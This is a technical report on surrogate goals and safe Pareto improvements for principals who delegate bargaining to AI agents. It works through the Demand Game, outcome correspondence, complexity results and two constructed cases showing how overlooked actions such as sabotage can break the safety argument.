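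Bob could even tell the agent to adopt whichever surrogate goal he would choose if he could work out the details. Baumann considered such indirect goals and noted that Alice cannot threaten a goal she cannot identify. Unless she can also work out the ideal surrogate, she may go back to the advertisements.

### When several people share a stake

Suppose Bob's sister Carol owns half of his business. Bob's agent minds Alice burning money, while Carol's agent minds Alice making a platinum sphere. Alice may still prefer a hostile campaign, because it puts pressure on both owners, whereas burning money puts pressure only on Bob. Baumann describes the same problem for a family whose members all want one of them to survive but adopt unrelated surrogate goals.

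Sharing a surrogate solves this problem for Bob and Carol, but not for people whose interests overlap only slightly. If Bob's landlord also adopted an aversion to Alice burning money, the landlord might pay to stop threats that would otherwise have barely affected him. Baumann says that ideally everyone would choose surrogates according to an *isometric mapping*, one that preserves distances, so that the more two people's real goals overlap, the more their surrogates would overlap.

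The number of people under threat affects how they respond. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers an extortionist who threatens ten people at once. Each has a reason to hold out in the hope that the others will pay, and anyone who does pay may suffer anyway because somebody else refused. The ten might also join forces to retaliate. A surrogate threat that affects more or fewer people than the default threat may therefore be easier or harder to use, even if it requires the same resources from the threatener.

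Baumann did not know how people could agree on such a mapping. Long random numbers would keep different people's surrogates distinct. People who wanted the same surrogate but could not communicate would need a *Schelling point*, an option that stands out enough for everyone to choose it independently. Some people might not want to follow the mapping. A rare surrogate might attract fewer threats, but a common one might be safer if others who share it are powerful enough to suppress threats against it.

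Oesterheld and colleagues add two complications. A default threat may draw in a third party that the surrogate threat would not. The target may also have responses to the default threat that do not apply to the surrogate threat. For example, Bob's agent could answer a hostile campaign with favourable advertising, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to a bonfire would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest directly measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

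### How much extra extortion cancels the benefit

Since exact neutrality is unlikely, a principal needs to know how many extra threats would wipe out the benefit of a surrogate. Take some invented figures. A threatener demands an asset worth 30 to the principal, and a default threat costs the principal 100 if she carries it out. The agent gives in 80% of the time, and she follows through after half of the refusals. The expected loss per threat is

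0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 24 + 10 = 34.

If the surrogate deflects every threat, only the loss of 24 remains. The principal then gains from the surrogate unless threats become more than about 42% more frequent (34/24 − 1). Larger demands could also cancel the gain, since giving up an asset worth 42.5 four times in five is an expected loss of 34.

If the surrogate deflects only a share *q* of threats, the loss per threat is 34 − 10*q*, and there is less room for extra threats:

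| Share of threats deflected | Expected loss per threat | Increase in threats that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31.5 | 8% |
| 50% | 29 | 17% |
| 75% | 26.5 | 28% |
| 100% | 24 | 42% |

These margins depend heavily on the other figures. If the threat did 1,000 of damage instead of 100, the default loss would be 124, and threats would have to become more than five times as frequent to cancel the benefit of full deflection. If the damage stays at 100 but the agent gives in 95% of the time, full deflection reduces the loss only from 31 to 28.5, and a 9% rise in threats cancels the benefit. A surrogate is therefore most valuable to a principal who has a lot to lose and whose agent refuses fairly often.

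The number of extra threats a friendly surrogate attracts depends on how likely threateners think surrender is. When carrying out a threat costs Alice $100, she profits from a binding threat if she thinks the chance of surrender is above 25%. If burning $80 has the same effect on the agent, that threshold falls to 21%. The extra threats come from people whose estimates lie between these thresholds, and Bob may have little idea how many there are.

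### Threateners whose costs are hidden

If Alice and Bob knew each other's costs exactly, Bob would only need to make the surrogate very slightly easier to threaten. A rational Alice would then switch to the surrogate threat because, as the Effective Altruism Foundation explains in its research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, it serves her just as well if the agent gives in and costs her less if it does not. But Alice may have private reasons to prefer advertising, such as her share in the advertising firm. Baumann concluded in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that Bob then faces a trade-off. To be reasonably sure of deflecting her, he has to make the surrogate noticeably easier to threaten, which weakens his bargaining position.

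*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this trade-off. Let θ be Alice's payoff from carrying out a threat, including any effect on her reputation. Only she knows θ, and she carries out the threat if θ is at least zero. Bob loses *R* if his agent gives in and *T* if Alice carries out the threat, so his agent gives in when *R* is less than *T* times the probability that θ is at least zero.

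With a surrogate goal, there are two such payoffs: θ_O for a threat against the original goal and θ_S for a threat against the surrogate. Alice threatens the surrogate if θ_S is greater than θ_O. If she carries out a threat with probability *p*, Bob's expected benefit is

*p* × *T* × P(θ_S > θ_O).

To estimate what Bob loses, Baumann treats the demand as a bargain. If the talks fail, Bob loses α*T* and Alice loses α*C*, where *C* is her cost of carrying out the threat and α, between 0 and 1, measures the threat's credibility. Baumann applies the *Nash bargaining solution*, which selects the settlement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with failure. Bob then pays α(*T* − *C*)/2. With *T* = $1,000, *C* = $100 and α = 1, this is $450. If a surrogate threat costs Alice only $80, he pays $460, so half of her saving comes out of his pocket. On average the surrogate costs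 him

α/2 × E[(θ_S − θ_O)⁺],

where E stands for the average and the plus sign means that cases in which the original threat is easier count as zero.

In a numerical example, Baumann assumes that θ_O and θ_S are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average of θ_S is µ higher than that of θ_O, where µ measures how much easier Bob has made the surrogate threat. The chance of deflection is then Φ(µ/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

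| µ | Chance of deflection | Bargaining loss (to be multiplied by α/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 |

Even at µ = 0, Bob loses something by adopting the surrogate, because Alice can now make whichever of two threats is easier for her. Each further increase in µ deflects fewer additional threats and adds a larger loss. But the benefit grows with *T* and the bargaining loss does not depend on it, so a surrogate may still be worthwhile if the threat is severe enough.

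Baumann warns that for some values of *T*, *p* and α, no level of µ may be worthwhile. His formulas give a slightly more favourable result. If µ is far enough below zero, the few threateners who still choose the surrogate save almost nothing by doing so, and Bob's benefit exceeds his loss. But the benefit and the loss are then both tiny, because hardly any threateners are deflected.

The model rests on the strong assumptions that Alice fully believes that Bob has the surrogate goal and that *p* stays the same whichever goal she threatens. Its two parts are also hard to reconcile, because the benefit comes from threats that Alice carries out, whereas the Nash solution describes talks that succeed and bases the price on costs that Bob is supposed not to know. Baumann acknowledges that his treatment of failed talks is debatable and says he is mainly interested in the model's qualitative behaviour.

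The assumption that the two payoffs are independent makes a large difference. If they had a correlation of 0.9, the gap between them would vary only about a third as much, and Bob could deflect 92% of threats at a bargaining loss of 0.65 instead of 2.05. This is a strong reason to choose a surrogate whose payoff depends on the same circumstances as the default threat's payoff.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda raises the possibility that an agent with a surrogate goal will adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third, each a little easier to threaten than the last. If each were 5% cheaper to threaten, ten steps would lower Alice's cost from $100 to about $60. By the bargaining formula, with α = 1, Bob would pay her about $20 more. To prevent this, Baumann would have the agent commit to making no further changes to its goals.

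### Whether to treat the two threats alike

If both threats cost Alice the same and Bob's agent responds to them in the same way, she has no reason to prefer either. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that she might therefore go on threatening to advertise. Bob can give her a reason to switch by having his agent give in more readily to the surrogate threat or less readily to the default one.

DiGiovanni describes a version of the first method. The agent responds to a surrogate threat as it would to an equally credible default threat that costs Alice slightly more, so it might treat the burning of $100 like a campaign that would cost Alice $101. A bigger difference can compensate her for the risk that the agent does not really mind the burning.

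The second method can be cheaper for Bob, but it is riskier. Suppose Alice binds herself to her threats, the agent gives in to either kind half the time, and the campaign secretly costs her only $20. She makes $140 on average by threatening to advertise and $100 by threatening to burn $100, so she advertises, and Bob loses $650 on average. He has two ways to make her switch:

| | Bob's average loss if Alice switches | Bob's average loss if she ignores the change | Alice's average gain if she switches |
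|---|---|---|---|
| Give in to burning just over 60% of the time | $180 | $650 | $140 |
| Give in to advertising just under 37.5% of the time | $150 | $738 | $100 |

Giving in less to advertising saves Bob $30 if Alice switches. But it leaves her $40 worse off than if he had done nothing, which gives her a motive to punish him. If she ignores the surrogate, perhaps because she does not understand it, Bob also loses more than he would by default. Oesterheld and colleagues regard this as the main drawback of changing how the agent responds to default threats. On these figures, Bob should use the second method only if he thinks Alice is at least 75% likely to respond to the change and does not expect her to punish him.

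Oesterheld and colleagues chose equal treatment for their experiments, partly because they thought it harder to implement. An agent capable of it could easily be told to give in less to default threats as well. Equal treatment also keeps an advantage that Baumann saw in adding a goal without weakening the original one. If Alice thinks the surrogate goal is a trick, the agent still responds to her default threats as before, so Bob is no worse off than he would be without the surrogate.

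Bob could work out the 60% and the 37.5% only if he knew that advertising costs Alice $20. If he believed it cost her $100, he would think a tiny adjustment was enough, and she would keep advertising. If he assumed it cost $20 when it actually cost $100, the first method would raise her average gain from $100 to $140 and encourage her to threaten him more often.

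## Arguing that an instruction is safe without predicting the agent

Bob could work out how often his agent should give in to each threat only because he knew how much the threats lowered Alice's payoff and how the two sides would behave. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed an argument that does not require such predictions. They pair every result the agents might reach by default with a result they would reach under the new instruction, and check that the new result is at least as good for every principal. Their main example is the desert dispute, which they call the Demand Game.

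### The Demand Game

Aliceland and Bobbesia each have four possible actions. A country can demand the desert with its army (DM), keep the army at home for defence and refrain from demanding (RM), send only its leader to demand the desert (DL), or refrain without raising an army at all (RL). Aliceland's payoff comes first:

| | DM | RM | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DM** (army demands) | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
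| **RM** (army stays at home) | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DL** (leader demands) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** (no army, no demand) | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country invades an unarmed one, so the armed country gets 5 and the unarmed one gets −5. If two leaders without armies clash, each country gets 1.

By default, each parliament tells its commission to play this game as well as it can. If both parliaments instead give the mutual instruction described earlier, the commissions raise no army and treat a clash of leaders as if it were worth −3 to each country, like a war. They then play this game:

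| | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The argument that the instruction is safe starts by removing the dominated actions from the default game. Whatever Bobbesia does, Aliceland is better off with either armed action than with either unarmed one. For example, RM earns it 0, 1, 5 and 5 against Bobbesia's four actions, while DL earns it −5, −5, 1 and 2. The same is true for Bobbesia. Competent commissions will therefore always arm by default, which leaves only the four cells at the top left.

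If DM is renamed DL and RM is renamed RL, those four cells are identical to the table for the game under the instruction. The two games are *isomorphic*, meaning that they differ at most in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. (A change of scale multiplies a player's payoffs by a positive number and adds a constant.) Commissions that would have gone to war in the first game should therefore produce a clash of leaders in the second, and the other results should correspond in the same way.

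Finally, compare what the countries really get in each case:

| Result by default | Payoffs | Result under the instruction | Real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand, and there is a war | −3, −3 | Both demand, and the leaders clash | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | Neither demands | 1, 1 |

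Neither country is worse off in any row, and both gain 4 in the first.

The parliaments need the false value of −3 as well as the ban on armies. Without it, the commissions would value a clash at 1, and demanding would strictly dominate refraining, since it earns 1 instead of 0 if the other side demands and 2 instead of 1 if it does not. Both would demand, and each country would get 1. That is better than war, but a country that would have won the desert by default would get 1 instead of 2. The false value keeps the commissions as cautious as they would have been with armies, so the country that would have won still wins.

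### What the instruction is worth

In the randomized equilibrium described earlier, each country demands the desert with probability 1/4, so its average payoff by default is

(1/16)(−3) + (3/16)(2) + (3/16)(0) + (9/16)(1) = 0.75.

Replacing the −3 with 1 raises the average to 1.00. More generally, if the probability of war is *w*, the instruction is worth 4*w* to each country. Since *w* cannot be negative, a parliament can accept the instruction without estimating *w*.

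An ordinary peace agreement is harder to reach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that two sides may reject a reasonable deal because each expects to do well without it. Suppose each parliament thinks there is a 70% chance that its own country will get the desert, a 20% chance that the other will, and a 10% chance of war. Each then values the default at 1.1 and turns down an agreement in which both refrain and each receives a payoff of 1. Their estimates cannot both be right, but both parliaments would accept the new instruction, because each expects it to be worth 1.5. Asking the parliaments for their estimates would not help much, since each has a motive to exaggerate its confidence to get better terms.

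### Outcome correspondence

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalise the matching step as follows. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the agents would bring about if they played a game Γ. The principal does not know what it is. Let Φ be a rule that gives, for each outcome of Γ, a list of outcomes of another game Γ′. There is an *outcome correspondence* between the two games, written Γ ~Φ Γ′, if

Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

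Whatever outcome the agents would have reached in the first game, the outcome of the second is on that outcome's list. In the Demand Game, the list for war contains only the clash of leaders. The list for any default outcome in which a country is unarmed is empty, which means the outcome never occurs. A list of every outcome in Γ′ would always be correct, but the principal would learn nothing from it.

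If one correspondence links Γ to Γ′ and another links Γ′ to Γ″, applying them in turn links Γ to Γ″. The argument about the desert combines two correspondences in this way, one from removing the unarmed actions and one from renaming the armed ones.

Their Theorem 3 says that an instruction is a safe Pareto improvement if and only if there is an outcome correspondence, which lists the possible replacements for each outcome of the default game, such that every replacement is at least as good for every principal as the outcome it replaces. If such a correspondence exists, no principal can end up worse off, so the instruction is safe. Conversely, if the instruction is safe, one can list for each default outcome every outcome that is at least as good for all the principals, and the outcome the agents actually choose will always be on the list.

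Whether a correspondence holds depends on the agents and does not follow from the theorem. Two sets of agents might play the same pair of games quite differently. A principal may have several theories about how the agents decide and no idea how likely each is. "With certainty" means the correspondence has to hold under all of them. To rule out theories under which it fails, the principal has to assume something about the agents.

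### Two assumptions about the agents

Assumption 1 is that agents never play a strictly dominated action, and that removing one from the game does not change what they play. The second part also rules out, for instance, an agent favouring an action merely because it dominates many others. The principal can apply the assumption repeatedly, since removing one action may make another dominated.

Game theorists have rarely questioned removing strictly dominated actions, but doing so makes sense only if the agents play the game once and cannot make commitments of their own. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players may keep cooperating because each fears that defecting would end the cooperation, even though defecting strictly dominates cooperating in any single round.

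The principal cannot safely extend the assumption to *weakly* dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In some games, removing these actions in one order leaves a single outcome, and removing them in another order leaves a different one. If removing them never affected how the agents play, the agents would have to produce both outcomes at once. The order of removal doesn't matter for strictly dominated actions.

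Removing actions that do worse than a random mixture of others also makes no difference. Suppose one action always earns 1, while a second earns 3 or 0 and a third earns 0 or 3, depending on the opponent's move. Neither alternative dominates the first action, but tossing a coin between them earns 1.5 on average whatever the opponent does. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld removed such actions too in randomly generated games, the share of games with a safe improvement rose by between 11.3% and 53.4% in relative terms, depending on the kind of improvement.

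Assumption 2 is that if two isomorphic games contain no strictly dominated actions, the agents play them in matching ways. Two games can sometimes be matched in several ways. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, replacing every move with the one that beats it produces the same game. If the agents had to respect that matching, those who play Rock would have to play Paper. The assumption therefore requires only that the agents follow one of the matchings. The principal does not need to know which, because Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that if one of them leaves everybody at least as well off, all of them do.

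The two assumptions are sometimes too weak to prove an improvement that looks obvious. In one variant of the Demand Game, Aliceland has a second military option, DM′. It has the same payoffs as DM against an armed Bobbesia, but its payoffs against an unarmed Bobbesia may differ slightly. Three of Aliceland's armed actions now survive, but it has only two unarmed actions to match them with, so the usual argument fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the argument works again if the principal also assumes that agents treat duplicate actions as one.

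### Whether real agents fit the assumptions

The theory would be useless if the two assumptions contradicted each other, so Oesterheld and Conitzer describe imaginary agents who satisfy both. Each agent owns an infinitely long book. Each page describes a game without dominated actions and recommends a numbered action. Every game without dominated actions is isomorphic to exactly one game in the book.

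To play a game, each agent first removes the dominated actions and finds the page for the remaining game in its book. It then translates the actions into the numbers on that page and follows the recommendation. If several translations are possible, all the agents use the same rule to pick one. Removing a dominated action beforehand changes nothing, since the agent would have removed it anyway, and isomorphic games lead to the same page. The agents may still end up at war, because their books can give different advice.

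This proves that such agents are possible, but real negotiators may also consider names, precedents and landmarks that do not appear in a payoff table. Such features can create Schelling points, also called *focal points*, which are the main objection to Assumption 2. Suppose Aliceland's army patrolled the desert for a century. If armies are involved, both commissions may expect Aliceland to make the demand and Bobbesia to refrain. There is no such precedent for visits by leaders, and Bobbesia's leader may be bolder than Aliceland's. Aliceland could then get 0 under the instruction instead of the 2 it would have got by default.

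Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that context that affects the agents' choices should be part of the description of the game. Assumption 2 then either does not apply or requires the principals to translate the context along with the actions. For example, the parliaments might tell both commissions to treat the old patrols as a precedent for visits by leaders. This preserves the assumption, but the parliaments now have to know which precedents their commissions would rely on. Oesterheld and Conitzer simply assume that no relevant context exists.

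In the Demand Game, at least, a failure of Assumption 2 can do only limited damage. The countries' real payoffs always add up to 2 if neither raises an army, and they never add up to more than 2 by default. A mismatch can therefore benefit one country at the other's expense, but it cannot leave both worse off.

Another approach relies less on how agents play an unfamiliar game. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), programs compute what the default programs would have done and, if that result is wasteful, replace it with a better one. The programs' design therefore links the two results.

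### When only one principal gives an instruction

The earlier example of two robots that share a resource comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's Complicated Temptation Game. The first robot either steals from the resource (T) or refrains (R), and the second either controls access tightly (C) or allows free access (F). The number after each letter is the project the robot works on.

| | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
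|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** (steal, Project 1) | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **T2** (steal, Project 2) | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **R1** (refrain, Project 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **R2** (refrain, Project 2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

By default, T1 strictly dominates R1 and T2 strictly dominates R2, so the first robot will steal. Once R1 and R2 are eliminated, tight control strictly dominates free access, and only the four cells at the top left remain. If the first player forbids theft, free access strictly dominates tight control instead. This leaves the four cells at the bottom right, each better for both players than the corresponding cell at the top left.

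The second player's payoffs already match across the two sets of cells, because each is exactly 1 higher without theft. The first player's payoffs do not all rise by the same amount. They are 2, 1, 1 and 4 with theft and 3, 3, 2 and 5 without, so the first player has to tell the robot to value the results without theft at 2, 1, 1 and 4.

If the robot used the real values, it would prefer Project 2 only when it thought the other robot's chance of choosing Project 1 was below two in three. By default, the threshold is three in four. The robots might therefore settle on Project 1 when they would otherwise have settled on Project 2, and the first player would get 3 instead of 4.

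The first player's other option is to commit to honest work on Project 2, which works only if the second player does not retaliate. As a reason to think the second player might, Oesterheld and Conitzer cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Standard theory predicts that the second person will accept next to nothing, yet people often split the money equally.

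Bob's surrogate goal is unilateral too, but the two assumptions are not enough to show that it is safe. Alice can still threaten him with advertisements rather than with burning money. If both threats cost her the same and the agent treats them alike, neither dominates the other. Making the burning a dollar cheaper would not be enough, because the threat to burn money would then dominate only weakly. Alice would save a dollar if the agent refused but gain nothing extra if it gave in.

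Bob can instead use the further assumption about duplicates. By default, Alice gains nothing by threatening to burn money, because the agent would ignore the threat. With the surrogate goal, she has two equivalent threats, and Bob assumes that, apart from which one she chooses, she and the agent will behave as if there were only one. Each default outcome in which she makes a threat then corresponds to two outcomes, one for each kind of threat. Neither Bob nor Alice is worse off in either of these than in the default outcome, so the surrogate goal is safe. Bob gains from it only if Alice sometimes chooses to burn money.

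### How hard it is to find a safe improvement

A proposed improvement is quick to check but may be slow to find. The principals first remove the dominated actions, which is easy. They then have to match the surviving actions with actions in the original game so that every result is at least as good for everyone. In the Demand Game, each country can match its two surviving actions with its original four in 12 ways, so there are 144 combinations for the two countries together. If each country had 20 actions and 10 survived, there would be about 4.5 × 10²³ combinations.

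Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game has a non-trivial safe improvement of this kind is *NP-complete*, even with only two players. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method for solving any of these problems that is fast in every case. A fast method for one would give fast methods for all the others. The proof shows that the search is at least as hard as finding a given network inside a larger one. Trying all the possibilities is still practical if only a few actions remain.

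Some games have no improvement of this kind. If no action is dominated, none can be eliminated, and matching the game with itself only rearranges the outcomes. Each player's payoffs across the whole table have the same total as before, so improving one outcome for a player means making another worse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that changing the agents' goals can then achieve only *simple* improvements, in which every possible result is at least as good for everyone as every default result. The desert dispute allows more than a simple improvement only because the countries could do without armies but never would by default.

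Other kinds of instruction can avoid both obstacles. In a token game, the agents make announcements, and a prior agreement determines what they then do. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that a computer can quickly decide whether a safe improvement of this kind exists if the principals know which outcomes are possible by default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld developed the idea in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). They later tested 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, and found that token games with payments between the players were substantially more effective than changes to the agents' goals.

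### What a principal gives up by insisting on safety

A principal who accepts only safe improvements will sometimes reject a good deal. Oesterheld and Conitzer give this example:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | −5, −5 | 4, 0 | 10, −100 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 10, −100 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | −100, 10 | −100, 10 | 3, 3 |

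Action a strictly dominates c, so the agents will choose between a and b. Suppose they always coordinate, with one playing a and the other b, and each is equally likely to get 4. Each principal then gets 2 on average by default. If both principals told their agents to play c, each would get 3 for certain.

This agreement is not safe, because one principal would have got 4 without it. The principals cannot find a safe substitute either, because no other outcome or lottery over outcomes gives one of them at least 4 without pushing the other below 0. A safe improvement therefore has to leave both coordinated outcomes as they are. It could replace the outcomes in which both agents choose a or both choose b, but those never occur here. Insisting on safety lowers each principal's average payoff by 1, so principals with good evidence about how their agents would play should choose c.

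The size of the loss depends on the game. In the armed part of the Demand Game, principals who can also agree on lotteries over the outcomes can safely achieve any average improvement on the default.

### Choosing between several safe improvements

The Demand Game has only one non-trivial safe improvement, but many games have several. Suppose each leader could also go to the desert under a different protocol, DL′, and that Aliceland peacefully takes the territory if both leaders do so. The parliaments could now replace war with either an ordinary clash of leaders, worth 1 to each country, or a clash under the new protocol, worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. If war has probability 1/16, the average payoffs are as follows:

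| | Aliceland | Bobbesia |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| War becomes an ordinary clash of leaders | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| War becomes a clash under the new protocol | 1.06 | 0.94 |

Both countries prefer either improvement to the default, but they disagree about which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*. In other games, a principal may not know which improvement it prefers. If one improvement mainly replaces war and another mainly improves the peaceful outcomes, the choice depends on how likely war is, which the principal wanted to avoid estimating.

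A principal can avoid the dispute by accepting whichever safe improvement the other side proposes, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. Bobbesia would then get at least 0.94 instead of 0.75. The two sides also need a rule for when both do this. In a symmetric game, a natural choice is a symmetric improvement, which here would be the ordinary clash.

A tougher principal might hold out for its favourite improvement, and if both principals do so, they may be left with the default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld examined this problem in random games. One of their measures was how much of its greatest possible gain a player kept under the improvement that the other player liked best. Changing the agents' goals tended to produce easier bargaining problems than the other methods did. Allowing payments tended to make bargaining harder, since the players could then also argue about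 how to divide the gains.

### Choosing a game for other people

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extended the method to anyone who can choose which of several games a group of agents will play. An auction designer, for example, might want to compare two sets of rules without predicting how people will bid under either. The designer may care about the bidders' welfare, one particular bidder or profit. One game is a *safe improvement* on another if its outcome is at least as good by the designer's standard in every case the assumptions allow.

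The designer can also make other assumptions about the agents. Suppose two players each get 8 if both choose a high-risk project and 7 if both choose a low-risk one. If they choose differently, the player with the high-risk project gets 0 and the other gets 4. If the designer makes the high-risk project more rewarding, it seems reasonable to assume that players who would have chosen it before will still choose it. Those who would have chosen the low-risk project may choose either one, so the correspondence lists both for them.

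Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, when the assumptions can be arbitrary, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is *co-NP-complete*. A counterexample is a way of playing all the games that fits the assumptions but makes the supposed improvement worse. Checking one is easy, but ruling them all out may take a very long time. Simple rules, such as chaining two correspondences or keeping only the outcomes that appear on both of two lists, miss some conclusions that follow from the assumptions.

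If the assumptions are *max-closed*, these rules derive everything that follows from them, and a computer can apply the rules quickly. Max-closed means that one can rank the outcomes of each game so that whenever a correspondence allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The two original assumptions and the one about the high-risk project all satisfy this condition.

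Finding a safe improvement can still be hard under the original assumptions. Comparing the games on a given list is fast, but a principal who can forbid any actions and assign any values to the outcomes has an enormous number of games to consider. The 2021 proof of NP-completeness covered only improvements derivable with a particular set of rules. The 2025 paper showed that the problem remains NP-complete if any valid derivation from the two assumptions counts.

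### What the principal has to know for the argument to work

A parliament can give the instruction in the Demand Game without knowing:

- how either commission chooses between demanding and refraining, or whether both use the same method;
- how likely war would be by default;
- which country would get the desert, or which commission is the better negotiator.

It does have to know:

- **Every action open to either side.** An extra action such as DM′ can survive the removal of dominated actions and leave the principals without a match for it.
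- **The payoffs.** Suppose war is really worth −6 to each country, but the parliaments tell the commissions to value a clash of leaders at −3. In the randomized equilibrium, each commission would demand the desert one time in seven by default but one time in four under the instruction, so the results would no longer match.
- **Which actions are dominated.** The comparison covers only the default results that remain after removing these actions. If the commissions might stay unarmed by default, the parliaments would have to consider those results too.
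- **That the agents cannot commit themselves further.** Commissions that could sign a binding treaty might agree by default to stay unarmed, even though arming strictly dominates staying unarmed.
- **That the agents have no conflicting interests and ignore irrelevant context.** A commission that wanted a war for its own reasons, or was guided by an old precedent about armies, might play the two games differently.

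## What goes wrong when the principal does not know all the options

A parliament can check the instruction in the Demand Game only against the actions it has thought of. Oesterheld and Conitzer give their principals a complete table of actions and payoffs, and so do Sauerberg and Oesterheld in the newest work on the subject. These principals still cannot predict how their agents will play. Someone who hires an expert negotiator may be unable to predict how the negotiator will play and may also not know all the possible actions and payoffs.

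Two cases, invented for this report along with their payoffs, show how much this can matter. Each adds to the Demand Game one action that the commissions know about but the parliaments have overlooked.

### Constructed case 1: sabotage

Suppose each country could also send saboteurs to wreck the other's ports and pipelines (S). The table gives Aliceland's payoff for each pair of actions. The game is symmetric, so Bobbesia's payoffs follow the same pattern.

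| Aliceland's action | against DM | against RM | against DL | against RL | against S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DM** (army demands) | −3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **RM** (army stays at home) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **DL** (leader demands) | −5 | −5 | 1 | 2 | −10 |
| **RL** (no army, no demand) | −5 | −5 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| **S** (sabotage) | −6 | −1 | 3 | 3 | −8 |

By default, nobody commits sabotage. A country with an army can guard its pipelines and hit back, and both armed actions do better than S whatever the other side does. The commissions therefore choose between DM and RM as before, and the parliaments have never had a reason to think about saboteurs.

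Now the parliaments tell their commissions to raise no military and to value a clash of leaders at −3. This rules out DM and RM but leaves S. The commissions play the following game, with Aliceland's payoff first:

| | DL | RL | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | −10, 3 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | −10, 3 |
| **S** | 3, −10 | 3, −10 | −8, −8 |

Sabotage now strictly dominates both other actions. It yields 3 against an unarmed country that sends no saboteurs, and −8 instead of −10 against one that sends them. Both commissions choose it and each country gets −8, much worse than the −3 it would have got from a war. If the commissions would have played the randomized equilibrium by default, each country would have averaged 0.75. The parliaments expected the instruction to raise this average to 1.00, but it lowers it by 8.75.

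The first step of the safety argument still holds, since competent commissions would have armed by default. The matching step fails because the two games are not isomorphic. Once the dominated actions are removed, the default game has four possible outcomes and the game under the instruction has one. That one outcome is mutual sabotage, which is worse for both countries than any of the default outcomes. Theorem 3 is still true, but the instruction was never a safe Pareto improvement and only appeared to be one because the table omitted a row and a column.

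The problem comes from banning armies, which had made sabotage pointless. The false value for a clash is not the cause, since sabotage would dominate even if the commissions valued a clash at its real worth of 1. Forbidding an action can make any other action that it used to dominate worth choosing. A parliament therefore has to know about bad options that no competent agent would choose by default, and experience is unlikely to reveal these because nobody uses them.

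Commissions that are better at finding options make the outcome worse. If both commissions had overlooked sabotage, as the parliaments did, they would have played the game the parliaments had in mind. If only Aliceland's commission thinks of sabotage, Aliceland gets 3, more than in any default outcome, and Bobbesia gets −10.

### Constructed case 2: a joint venture

In a version of the example without sabotage, a foreign oil company is willing to develop the desert and guard the wells with its own staff. Either country can sign up to this joint venture (K), and both do well if both sign.

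| Aliceland's action | against DM | against RM | against DL | against RL | against K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DM** | −3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **RM** | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **DL** | −5 | −5 | 1 | 2 | −5 |
| **RL** | −5 | −5 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| **K** (joint venture) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Signing up strictly dominates all four original actions. If the parliaments had simply told their commissions to do as well as they could, both would have signed and each country would have got 4.

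The parliaments do not know about the oil company, so they tell their commissions to choose only between DL and RL, and the commissions obey. The countries then get 1 each, or 2 and 0, depending on who makes the demand. Each country gets 2 to 4 less than it would by default.

This time the error is in the first step, where the parliaments removed the unarmed actions and concluded that the commissions would choose between the armed ones. With K in the table, the armed actions are removed too. The parliaments' matching of armed results with unarmed results is still correct, but it improves on results that would never have occurred. They hired the commissions because experts are good at finding options like the oil company, but their instruction kept the experts from using what they found.

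### Lists of permitted and forbidden actions

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe their instruction in two ways. Formally, the agents may "select only from {DL,RL}", which is a list of permitted actions. Informally, they are told "to not raise a military", which forbids two actions and allows everything else. The two versions are equivalent in their four-action game. In *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, Auster and Pavoni (2024) point out that, in contracts generally, *ruling in* and *ruling out* actions are equivalent if the principal knows every action, but a principal who only rules actions out is exposed to ones she does not anticipate.

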